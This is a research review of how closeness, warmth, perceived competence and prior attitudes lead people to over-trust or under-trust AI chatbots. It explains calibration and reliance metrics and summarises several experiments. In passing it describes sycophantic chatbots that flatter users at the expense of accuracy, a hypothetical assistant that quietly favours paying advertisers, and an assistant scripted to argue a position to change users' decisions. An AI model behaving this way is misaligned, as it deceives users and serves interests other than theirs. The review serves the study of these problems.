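# How closeness and prior attitudes lead people to trust AI systems too much or too little

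## What misaligned trust is and how it is measured

People who use a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT or Gemini must decide how much to rely on what it tells them. Few can check every answer, so they go by other signs, such as how the conversation feels and what they already thought of AI. Trust is misaligned when it is higher or lower than the system's actual ability, or the motives of the company behind it, would justify. Researchers call these errors over-trust and under-trust, and both cause harm.

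Suppose two tenants, Anna and Ben, show an assistant the same rental contract and ask how to move out. The assistant correctly gives the notice period as two months, but also says the deposit can cover the last month's rent, which the contract forbids. Anna has talked to the assistant most evenings since spring and feels that it knows her. She accepts the whole reply, skips the last payment and owes a late fee. Ben thinks AI is hype and asked only because a friend nagged him. He dismisses the whole reply, gives notice a month late and pays for a flat he has already left. Both judged the reply by how they already felt about the assistant or AI, which had no bearing on whether its claims were correct.

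### Trust, reliance and closeness

Most researchers in this field use "trust" to mean an attitude. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of why people use machines badly, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when that person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the user feels about it. Closeness is the user's feeling of connection to the system. It differs from warmth, which is a friendly or caring manner in the system's replies. Ben's dismissal came from a prior attitude, which is a belief or feeling about AI that a user holds before the interaction starts.

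Lee and See place trust midway in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and a person can trust a system without going on to use it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

People can also rely on an AI system without trusting it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One of them, a medical student, had asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only late that it had invented a key figure. The mistake did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A musician in the same study felt that the AI was "invested in my growth". Among participants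 who felt that chatbots had made them more capable, even serious errors did little to change how much they used them, and Beacock and colleagues conclude that trust alone cannot explain use. The study was small and included only people who already used chatbots daily, so it cannot show how common the student's or the musician's attitude is.

In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on programming assistants and found articles that equated trust with the likelihood that a programmer accepts the suggested code. But a programmer may accept code she distrusts, for example because she has a deadline.

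### Trust for what, and in whom

Anna's trust has more than one part. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) separates the belief that an assistant can do the job from the belief that it is on the user's side. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind and its partners, calls these competence trust and alignment trust. Both works add that users can place either kind in the assistant or in its developer, which gives four places where trust can go wrong.

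Competence trust in the assistant fails when someone who knows little about money lets it manage her savings and cannot spot a bad recommendation. Competence trust in the developer fails when users wrongly assume that the company knows how to make the product safe. Manzini and colleagues illustrate misplaced alignment trust in the assistant with a medical chatbot whose developer trained it on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. The chatbot's advice sounds compelling but is unsafe, even though nobody at the company wishes the user harm.

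Their example for the developer's motives is a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to her taste, while its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her. The assistant may be excellent at booking travel, and a test of its accuracy would find nothing wrong, so a high competence score cannot establish alignment.

Under-trust has the same structure. A person who tried an early version may underrate what a later one can do. Others may refuse a system that would in fact serve their interests. Manzini and colleagues worry that such distrust will not fall at random, since older people and communities that earlier technologies harmed have more reason for it, and that refusal could then widen the gap between people who benefit from AI and people who do not. (Psychologists have a related term, algorithm aversion, for a reluctance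 to use an algorithm's judgement even where it beats a person's.)

### From "it cares about me" to "it knows what it is doing"

Closeness leads to competence trust in two steps. First, friendliness produces alignment trust. Gabriel and colleagues draw here on an older distinction between cognitive trust, which rests on weighing evidence, and emotional trust, which rests on ties that make a person comfortable depending on someone. Human-like behaviour in an assistant encourages a sense of familiarity, which leads users to see the system as sharing their interests. People can form such bonds while knowing that they are talking to a machine and without believing that it has feelings, so anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a system, helps but is not required.

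In the second step, people infer good answers from good intentions, and Lee and See's framework suggests how. They list three kinds of information that support trust in a machine: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People who lack one kind can infer it from another. Someone who feels sure that an assistant exists to help her, but has never tested its legal knowledge, can infer from its purpose how it works, and from that how well it performs.

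Between people, it can be reasonable to take friendliness as a sign of goodwill, and goodwill as a sign of a reliable answer. A friend who cares about you will often admit that she doesn't know, or look it up, because a bad answer could hurt you. Her goodwill makes her answers somewhat more reliable, though it doesn't give her expertise. A chatbot can put the same sympathetic sentence before both right and wrong answers, in which case the sentence doesn't help the user tell them apart. The chatbot's friendliness is also weak evidence that the company's interests match the user's, because a developer who wants an appealing product has a reason to make it friendly either way.

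Gabriel and colleagues cite research in which socially responsive behaviour, such as a personalised reaction, consistently raised emotional trust and even made up for low reliability. They caution that most studies of this kind took place in controlled settings. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) write that friendliness and closeness can make fallible information seem trustworthy, while a bias against the agent can undermine trust in its output regardless of quality. "Parasocial" describes a one-sided relationship, such as a fan's with a celebrity. Maeda and Quan-Haase built their framework from earlier literature and did not test it.

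The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It picked keywords out of typed sentences and turned them into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

### What automation research already had words for

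Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied the same two errors in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, because people stop listening to a warning that has gone off for nothing. Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

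Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. The term is useful because it shifts some of the blame from the user to the people who chose the design.

Lee and See then named three properties of well-placed trust. Calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it really is. (Expected calibration error measures something else, the match between a model's own stated confidence and its accuracy.) Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, even a large change in a system's capability barely changes how much people trust it. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system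 as a whole. Anna and Ben both lacked specificity, since each made a single judgment about a reply that contained one good claim and one bad one.

### Counting the errors

Where questions have known answers, reliance is easy to put into numbers. Overreliance is the share of the system's wrong answers that a user accepts, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that a user rejects:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

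underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

A hypothetical assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. In this example, users who reject a wrong answer find the right one half the time, and users who reject a right answer end up with a wrong one. User A accepts all 100 answers. User B is wary and accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. User C accepts 66 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones.

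| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 33% | 29% | 60 |
| C | 66 | 10 | 33% | 6% | 76 |

B catches 20 of the assistant's 30 mistakes and corrects half of them, which gains 10 points. But B also rejects 20 correct answers, and so finishes 10 points behind A, who accepts every answer. C catches the same number of mistakes as B but rejects only 4 correct answers. A study that reported only overreliance would rate B and C as equal, even though C scores 16 points higher.

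In this example, rejecting a wrong answer gains the user half a point on average, while rejecting a right answer loses a whole point. Doubt therefore helps only when more than two thirds of the answers a user rejects are wrong.

Good calibration alone does not ensure a good score. A fourth user knows that the assistant is right 70% of the time, so she accepts 70 answers picked at random. On average she keeps 49 right answers and repairs 4.5 of the 9 mistakes she rejects, for a score of 53.5, the lowest of the four. Her overall estimate is correct, but she does not know which answers to doubt. Closeness and dislike of AI are feelings about the whole system, so either can raise or lower the number of answers a person accepts without helping them choose between answers as C does. Closeness pushes a user towards behaving like A, and dislike pushes a user towards rejecting right and wrong answers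 alike.

The scores weight all mistakes equally. When accepting a single error could lead to a lethal drug dose, A's habit is the worst in the table, whatever the total.

### Measuring what people feel and what they say

Researchers can observe reliance in what people do, but they mostly have to ask people about closeness and trust. The usual measure of closeness is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which the psychologists Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan introduced in 1992. It shows seven pairs of circles, with one circle in each pair for the respondent and one for the other person. The circles are separate in the first pair and overlap almost completely in the last. The respondent picks the pair that best describes the relationship. SPARQtools' *Inclusion of Other in Self* (2022), a guide for people who run surveys, gives the scoring as 1 for no overlap, 4 for equal overlap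 and 7 for the most overlap.

*Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested whether such a crude instrument works. In an online study, 120 Americans were asked to think of the person closest to them, a friend or an acquaintance. The average score was 5.2 for the closest person, 3.7 for a friend and 2.3 for an acquaintance. In a larger study of 452 people, the circles, which take less than a minute, correlated at 0.85 with an index that combined several longer questionnaires (1 would be a perfect match). In the same study, the circles correlated more strongly with a scale of affection (0.79) than with a scale of good opinion of the other person (0.56), so even between people, feeling close to someone is not quite the same as thinking highly of them.

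Researchers have since put an AI in the second circle. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) uses an adapted version of the scale to measure how much users feel they overlap with their AI companions. But the evidence that the scale works comes from human relationships, so a 4 for a chatbot may not mean "slightly closer than a friend". The scale is safer for comparing two groups who used different chatbots, or one group at the start and end of a month. It doesn't measure why people feel close to a chatbot or whether they would take its advice.

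Trust questionnaires differ a good deal in what they measure. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measures trust with three statements, including "The chatbot is reliable" and "I can trust the chatbot", and measures competence and warmth with separate items. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) has five items for cognitive trust and five for affective (emotional) trust. Two studies that both report "higher trust" may therefore have found different things. Testing whether closeness to an AI also increases trust in its competence requires a questionnaire that measures that trust separately from emotional trust.

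Low trust and distrust may be different things as well. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the field's most widely used trust questionnaire. Its designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the data fitted better with two separate dimensions, so a person can score high or low on both. Ben, who actively distrusts AI, and someone who has never thought about it would both score low on trust, but they might respond quite differently to a good answer.

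None of these questionnaires can replace observing what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Participants rated the chatbot on moral trust and performance trust, and also said whether they had been in the right in a situation of their own and whether they should apologise. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so a researcher who had only the trust scores might have concluded that the labels worked.

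For that reason, the more careful experiments take several measures at once. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the models received personal information about the user. The study measured closeness and perceived competence separately, and both depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the model had this information. To measure overreliance, the study asked participants to propose new uses for a household item, and they believed that part of their bonus depended on proposing plausible ones. The AI gave them some impossible suggestions, which were an error to accept regardless of how they felt about the model.

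### Is trust the right concept?

Some philosophers think it is a category error to speak of trusting AI. They argue that trusting someone means expecting goodwill or a kept commitment, and being open to betrayal. On this view, a machine has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a bridge. If it fails, they can be disappointed but not betrayed. Baltes and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using the phrase to look ethical.

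Manzini and colleagues grant that an AI system cannot literally betray anyone, but they give three replies to the objection that people can therefore only rely on such a system, not trust it. People can trust it in a derived sense, through the people who built and tested it. Many users experience the relationship as one of trust while knowing what they are talking to. And mere reliance assumes a regularity that these systems often lack. The second reply matters most for measurement. Even if Anna's trust in a machine rests on a philosophical mistake, she still trusted it and did not pay her rent. The objection remains relevant to alignment, where it directs attention to the developer, which does have motives. Manzini and colleagues also note an argument that people who cannot judge another party's motives, and may have competing interests, should ask for guarantees instead of extending trust.

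A newer objection accepts that people trust AI but denies that calibrating this trust should be the general goal. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but it did not make her decision a good one, because the better question may have been whether to wait, turn back or call someone who knew the terrain.

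Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where they are not and perhaps cannot be. Calibration needs a correct answer to compare against, a stable standard and a fixed set of choices. Large-world decisions often lack all three, and the AI may change what the user wants. Benk and Sokol argue that existing formal treatments of calibration do not solve this, because they assume known goals and an optimal benchmark and so work only for small-world problems. Their criticism is that the field applies calibration to problems it does not suit, not that trust is irrelevant.

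They are right about the limits, which apply to the formulas above. Overreliance can be measured exactly when a question has a correct answer, as with a notice period or a drug dose. A percentage would be falsely precise for a question like whether to leave a partner, which has no correct answer. But much of what people ask in large-world situations contains small-world parts, such as the length of the hiker's path, and people can be badly wrong about those. The objection also applies less to alignment trust than to competence trust. Whether a hotel paid to be on the list is a matter of fact, even though there may be no fact about which holiday is best for a particular user.

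## Which qualities of a chatbot make people feel close to it and trust it

How friendly a chatbot's replies are and how expert they sound might both affect how close users feel to it and how much they trust it, though not necessarily to the same degree. Researchers can separate these effects by changing one quality at a time and asking people to rate the result.

### Warmth and competence

The two categories come from social psychology. Someone who meets a stranger must quickly judge whether the stranger means well or ill, and whether they can act on those intentions. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) calls these judgements warmth and competence. People often rate a group high on one and low on the other. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) reports that people tend to pity groups that seem warm but incompetent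 and to envy groups that seem competent but cold.

Perceived warmth resembles alignment trust, since both concern intentions, and perceived competence resembles competence trust. These similarities make some experiments hard to interpret. In *Stereotype Content*, Fiske counts both trustworthiness and friendliness as part of warmth. If warmth is defined this way, a finding that people trust warm chatbots more is partly circular.

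Judgements of warmth and competence also help to predict which machines people choose to work with. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) ran three experiments in which 501 people played a coin-collecting game with AI agents that never spoke. In the basic version, a player gained one point for any coin, but the partner lost two points if the coin was the partner's colour. Some agents had learned to leave the partner's coins alone, and players rated these as much warmer. In the last experiment, players could choose to play another round with the same agent or play alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their scores did. Similarly, in *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's AI tutors, learners who rated a tutor as warmer or more competent were more willing to use it again. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that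 warmth made them more willing.

In the coin game, an agent's warmth was useful information for players because the agent could seem warm only by treating them well, but one line in a chatbot's instructions can make it seem warm.

### Four qualities at three levels

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, wrote such instructions for Google's Gemini 2.0. Their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, knew they were talking to an AI. Each discussed one assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships.

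For 58 participants, the prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the prompts set the same three levels of cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the person's feelings). Each participant had 18 interactions, two with each of the nine combinations of levels, and rated the chatbot after each pair. A single question measured trust ("To what extent do you trust this AI?"), and the overlapping circles measured closeness. The table gives the change in average rating, on scales from 1 to 7, when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

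| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 | no detectable effect | +0.50 |
| Closeness | +0.76 | +0.41 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 | no detectable effect | +0.87 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no detectable effect | +0.49 | +0.37 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but warmth had nearly twice the effect of competence on how close people felt to the chatbot. Competence also made the chatbot seem far more useful but not more human, so people can come to trust a chatbot much more without seeing it as more of a person.

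Most of the effects levelled off at the medium setting. Raising warmth to medium added 0.54 points of trust, and raising it from medium to maximal added nothing detectable. Raising competence to medium added 1.97 points, and raising it further added only about a third of a point. A company that makes an already friendly chatbot friendlier can therefore expect little extra trust, at least when people first meet it.

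Warmth also raised trust by about the same amount at every level of competence. Kadambi and colleagues tested whether the two qualities interacted and found no sign of it. Participants gave a friendly chatbot extra trust even when its replies were at the lowest competence setting, where extra trust was least likely to be deserved. (In their discussion, Kadambi and colleagues write that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their own test found no significant interaction there either.)

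### What the competence setting changed

"Competence" in this experiment was a manner that Kadambi and colleagues requested in a prompt. The prompt described it as a perceived ability to achieve goals and associated it with intelligence, efficiency, skilfulness and confidence. A model could follow that instruction by giving better answers or by giving the same answers with more assurance, and they did not score any answers for accuracy. The large effect of competence, an extra 2.3 points of trust, could therefore mean that users rightly trusted a more capable system, that a confident tone misled them, or some of both.

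In some settings, a chatbot's manner can affect trust more than the quality of its advice does. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

The prompt for the warmth setting listed trustworthiness among the traits of a warm speaker, along with friendliness, kindness and sincerity. Some of the 0.6-point gain in trust may therefore have come from asking the model to seem trustworthy, which is the same circularity as in Fiske's definition.

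The warmth and competence settings each also affected ratings of the other quality. Maximal competence raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth by 0.86 points, and maximal warmth raised ratings of its competence by 0.40. The second result is relevant to the idea that people infer good answers from good intentions. Friendly replies did seem more skilled to readers, but the effect was small on a seven-point scale.

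Cognitive empathy, too, may have increased trust by making the chatbot seem more competent. The prompts for cognitive empathy were meant to raise ratings of how well the chatbot could take the user's perspective, but they raised those ratings by only 0.31 points and perceived competence by 0.80. A chatbot that understands what someone is asking will usually seem better at its job.

### Closeness without trust

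In the table, affective empathy raised closeness by 0.27 points but had no detectable effect on trust. This counts somewhat against a strong link between the two, because trust should also have risen if feeling close to a chatbot were enough to make people trust it. However, the expected rise was small. Warmth raised trust by about 0.8 points for each point it raised closeness. At that rate, affective empathy would raise trust by only about 0.2 points, and an experiment of this size would often miss a difference that small.

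The conversation topic affected closeness slightly more than warmth did. Among participants in the warmth and competence group, those who discussed relationships or healthy living gave an average closeness score of 2.51, compared with 1.68 for those who discussed biology or history. However, trust did not differ detectably between these two sets of participants. People may feel closer to a chatbot simply because they have told it something personal. This comparison is less precise than the others because it compares about 30 people with about 30 different people.

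All of these closeness scores are low. Even the personal topics produced an average score near the average for an acquaintance in the study by Gächter and colleagues. Participants had only two interactions with each version, so the experiment measured first impressions and did not test what happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user over several weeks. Participants also used nine versions in a row, which probably made the differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses one assistant.

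### Teenagers and a chatbot that claims to care

First impressions may be stronger in younger people. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) studied 284 US children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Instead of talking to a chatbot live, the parents and children all read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student about a group project in which her classmates had ignored her ideas.

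In the relational version, the chatbot spoke as a friend might ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the transparent version, it was supportive but said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it mentioned what many students go through. The two texts were 175 and 179 words long, and both encouraged the student to talk to her group.

The young readers rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer than the transparent one, averaging 3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale, and trusted it more, at 3.95 against 3.64. They found the two styles similarly helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that relational language mainly changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot, not how useful they think it is.

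The evidence for that contrast is thin. The relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a bigger gap in raw points than the gap in trust. After adjustment for traits such as age, the difference in trust was statistically significant (P = 0.015) and the difference in helpfulness narrowly missed significance (P = 0.082), which doesn't show that the styles were equally helpful. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis while allowing for experience with AI and for mental health diagnoses. They list the differences in closeness, liking and human-likeness as holding up, but not the difference in trust. The evidence on closeness is therefore much stronger than the evidence on trust.

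The trust rating is also hard to interpret, because it came from a single item that ran from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". A 12-year-old might have taken this to mean trusting the chatbot to give good advice or trusting it to keep a secret. The conversations also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which differences mattered. The relational chatbot used the first person, praised the student and promised to be there, while the transparent one did none of these and said it had no feelings.

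When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 67% of the adolescents who expressed a view chose the relational one, 14% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents choosing for their children were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the relational one. Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who chose the transparent one. They also reported more anxiety, averaging 51 compared with 45 on a scale where 50 is typical for their age. Kim and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they cannot tell whether distress draws young people to relational chatbots. If it does, the users who feel closest to a chatbot will often be those who have the fewest people to check its advice with.

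### Whether one good impression spreads

A single question about trust cannot show whether a user trusts a chatbot's skill or its intentions. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used separate sets of questions to measure trust in ability, integrity and benevolence. Trust in ability corresponds to competence trust, and trust in benevolence corresponds to alignment trust.

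They also tested whether evidence of one capability leads people to assume others. Their 270 participants, all Reddit users in the United States, installed a browser extension that showed an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also labelled the post's topics and checked its facts. Half of the assistants in each group also briefly explained how they had reached their output.

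Participants noticed the extra functions and rated the assistant as more versatile. They also rated it as slightly more intelligent, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the three kinds of trust rose reliably. The explanation had no reliable effect on any measure, although three quarters of the people who received one remembered seeing it. A list of features did not persuade people that the assistant was good at its job. Watching an assistant succeed at something difficult might have a larger effect, but Mao and colleagues did not test this.

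In the same survey, people who thought the assistant more intelligent also tended to trust its ability, benevolence and integrity more, especially its ability. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person rated its benevolence higher, but not its ability or integrity. This suggests that anthropomorphism is linked to alignment trust but has little to do with competence trust.

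That would limit the harm from human-like design, since someone could believe that an assistant was on her side without believing that it knew the law. But if seeming like a person makes an assistant seem more intelligent, human-likeness could still raise trust in its competence, and comparing only people who thought it equally intelligent would hide that effect. Mao and colleagues assumed instead that seeming intelligent makes an assistant seem more human-like. Their survey cannot show which assumption is right, because people answered all the questions at the same time. Few people found the assistant human-like, and the average rating was 2.6 out of 7.

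### From trust to a decision

In all of these chatbot studies, people rated a system without having to act on its advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) also asked people to make a decision. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. A group of experts had assessed the risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants chose whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

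They then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. It ended its answers by encouraging participants to look at the budget again, but never told them which way to decide. The assistant came in four versions. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and it either explained its points through the participant's own job or hobbies or did not. The warm versions used greetings, praise for the question and emojis. Afterwards, participants decided again.

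In each version, between 38% and 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Of those who had initially approved it, 57% changed their minds. Of the 116 who had initially rejected it, 11 switched to approving it. Warmth had no detectable effect on these decisions, even though participants rated the warm versions almost a point higher for warmth on a seven-point scale.

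Warmth did not increase trust here either. On its own, it made the assistant less persuasive. Participants' confidence in the experts fell by 11 points after they talked with the plain, neutral assistant, but by 4 after they talked with the warm assistant that did not mention their background. It fell by 8 points when the assistant was both warm and personal, which was not reliably different from the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent or too eager to persuade, but they did not test this.

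The result fits the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues better than it seems to. Participants rated even the neutral assistant 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the comparison was between a fairly warm chatbot and a very warm one. Kadambi and colleagues also found no further gain in trust in that range. Neither study suggests that emojis would make users trust an ordinary, polite assistant more.

People with more of what Yazan and colleagues call "competent trust" in the assistant were somewhat more likely to end up rejecting the budget (standardised coefficient 0.21, where 0 means no link). By a rough calculation from their model, people who had first approved the budget were about seven percentage points more likely to reject it with each extra point on the seven-point trust scale. Emotional trust had no reliable link with the decision.

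The name of the measure is misleading. Its three items cover the assistant's honesty, lack of bias and integrity, but not its skill, so it is closer to what this report calls alignment trust. Participants also answered these items after making their decision. Someone who has just sided with an assistant against a panel of experts has a reason to call it honest, so the decision may have produced the trust.

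The size of the switch is also hard to interpret. Every participant talked to the assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds after simply being asked twice. No one received the same arguments from a human critic either, so many people may have been responding to the arguments, regardless of who made them. Because the scenario had no correct answer, the figures measure how much people relied on the assistant but not whether they relied on it too much.

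### The weakest link

A chatbot's manner influences users' behaviour through closeness and trust, but the evidence is weaker for each successive step. Manner clearly affects how close users feel to the chatbot, as two experiments found using different methods and age groups. Manner also affects trust, but a competent manner affects it far more than a warm one does.

It is less certain whether closeness itself creates trust. None of these researchers could change how close people felt without also changing the replies or the topic, and warm replies might raise closeness and trust separately. In some cases closeness rose without any detectable rise in trust, which suggests that the two are only weakly connected.

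The link from trust to action has the weakest support. The only direct evidence for it here is a modest correlation, and trust was measured after the decision. In the flood experiment, people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant less but were more likely to follow it. The study of warning labels on sycophantic chatbots found a similar gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them.

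A small effect of warmth on trust and a small effect of trust on reliance also multiply into a very small effect of warmth on reliance. If each extra point of trust causes a rise of seven percentage points in reliance, the 0.6 points that Kadambi and colleagues gained by going from minimal to maximal warmth would change about four decisions in every hundred. This estimate is rough because the two studies worded their questions about trust differently. But an experiment would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect such a difference reliably, and Yazan and colleagues had about 100. Their result rules out a large effect of warmth on decisions but provides little evidence about a small one, which could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

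Warmth might also change what people do without changing how much they say they trust the system. Yazan and colleagues cite their earlier study of a warm search assistant, *The Decision to Verify*, in which warmth made people more likely to accept answers mainly when they were unsure. The city in the flood experiment was invented, so participants had nothing to lose by being wrong and may have had little reason to worry about being unsure.

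## A friendly search assistant that is wrong half the time

*The Decision to Verify* suggests that warmth sways people mainly when they are unsure. In this experiment, the same three researchers who created the fictional city of Harborview gave people a chatbot that was wrong on half of the questions, let them look anything up, and recorded which web pages they opened. Unlike the vote on the flood barrier, these questions had correct answers, so the researchers could count both overreliance and underreliance.

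### Six questions with a tempting wrong answer

Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. The screen already showed an answer to each question from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones, and the questions it got wrong were chosen at random. Each participant was also randomly assigned either a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout.

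One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test in a 2001 study. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed in a better-known 2006 study. Several websites make the same mistake.

The researchers ran the neutral chatbot with web search until it had given both a right and a wrong answer to each question, with working links. The warm chatbot then rewrote these answers, keeping the claims but changing the tone. Every warm version opened with "Amazing question!", added emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the comparison was again between a very warm chatbot and a fairly warm one.

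A button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked. However, most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may be less concerned about privacy or more patient than most users.

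### What warmth did to agreement

The researchers report their results as log-odds coefficients, which are easier to understand as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, which is the number by which the odds are multiplied.

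When the chatbot's answer was wrong, the coefficient for warmth was 0.72, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one, and someone with a 20% chance would have a 34% chance. These figures are for one person facing one question. Averaged over people with very different habits, the odds ratio is roughly 1.7, based on a standard approximation.

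| Predictor | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | Odds of finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm style instead of neutral | × 1.9 (p = .057) | × 2.1 (p = .030) | × 0.75 (p = .35) |
| Higher trust in chatbots | × 1.7 (p = .005) | × 2.0 (p < .001) | × 0.69 (p = .028) |
| Question seems harder for the chatbot | × 0.21 (p < .001) | × 0.15 (p < .001) | × 2.5 (p < .001) |

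The trust and difficulty rows show the effect of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), which is 1.15 points on the seven-point trust scale and about two points on the seven-point difficulty scale. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the predictor had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

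The researchers conclude that warmth leads people to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong, which they consider more worrying than a general increase in agreement. But the table gives little reason to think that warmth worked differently on wrong answers. The ratios for right and wrong answers are almost the same, and their p-values fall just on either side of .05. For all answers together, the ratio was 1.6 and not significant (p = .077). If the effect is real, the simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to accept anything the chatbot told them.

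This also weakens the explanation about uncertainty. The researchers argue that people who received a wrong answer found conflicting information elsewhere, became unsure, and relied on the friendly tone to decide. They asked participants how confident they were in each answer, but did not test whether warmth influenced them more when they were less confident.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result for wrong answers. The data are compatible with any odds ratio from about 1.1 to 3.9, which would raise a 50% chance to anywhere between 52% and 80%. The researchers also tested warmth against five measures of agreement or accuracy, and only this one reached significance. A common correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01. Finally, their model adjusts for trust, confidence, perceived difficulty and pages visited. Warmth could have changed any of these, and adjusting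 for them can hide part of its effect or create a false one. A plain comparison of how often the two groups accepted wrong answers would be easier to interpret.

Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy either. Across all six questions, people with the warm chatbot did slightly better, if anything (odds ratio 1.2, p = .23). Being more willing to agree with the chatbot need not lower accuracy, because some people who reject a wrong answer pick another wrong option, and agreeing helps whenever the chatbot is right.

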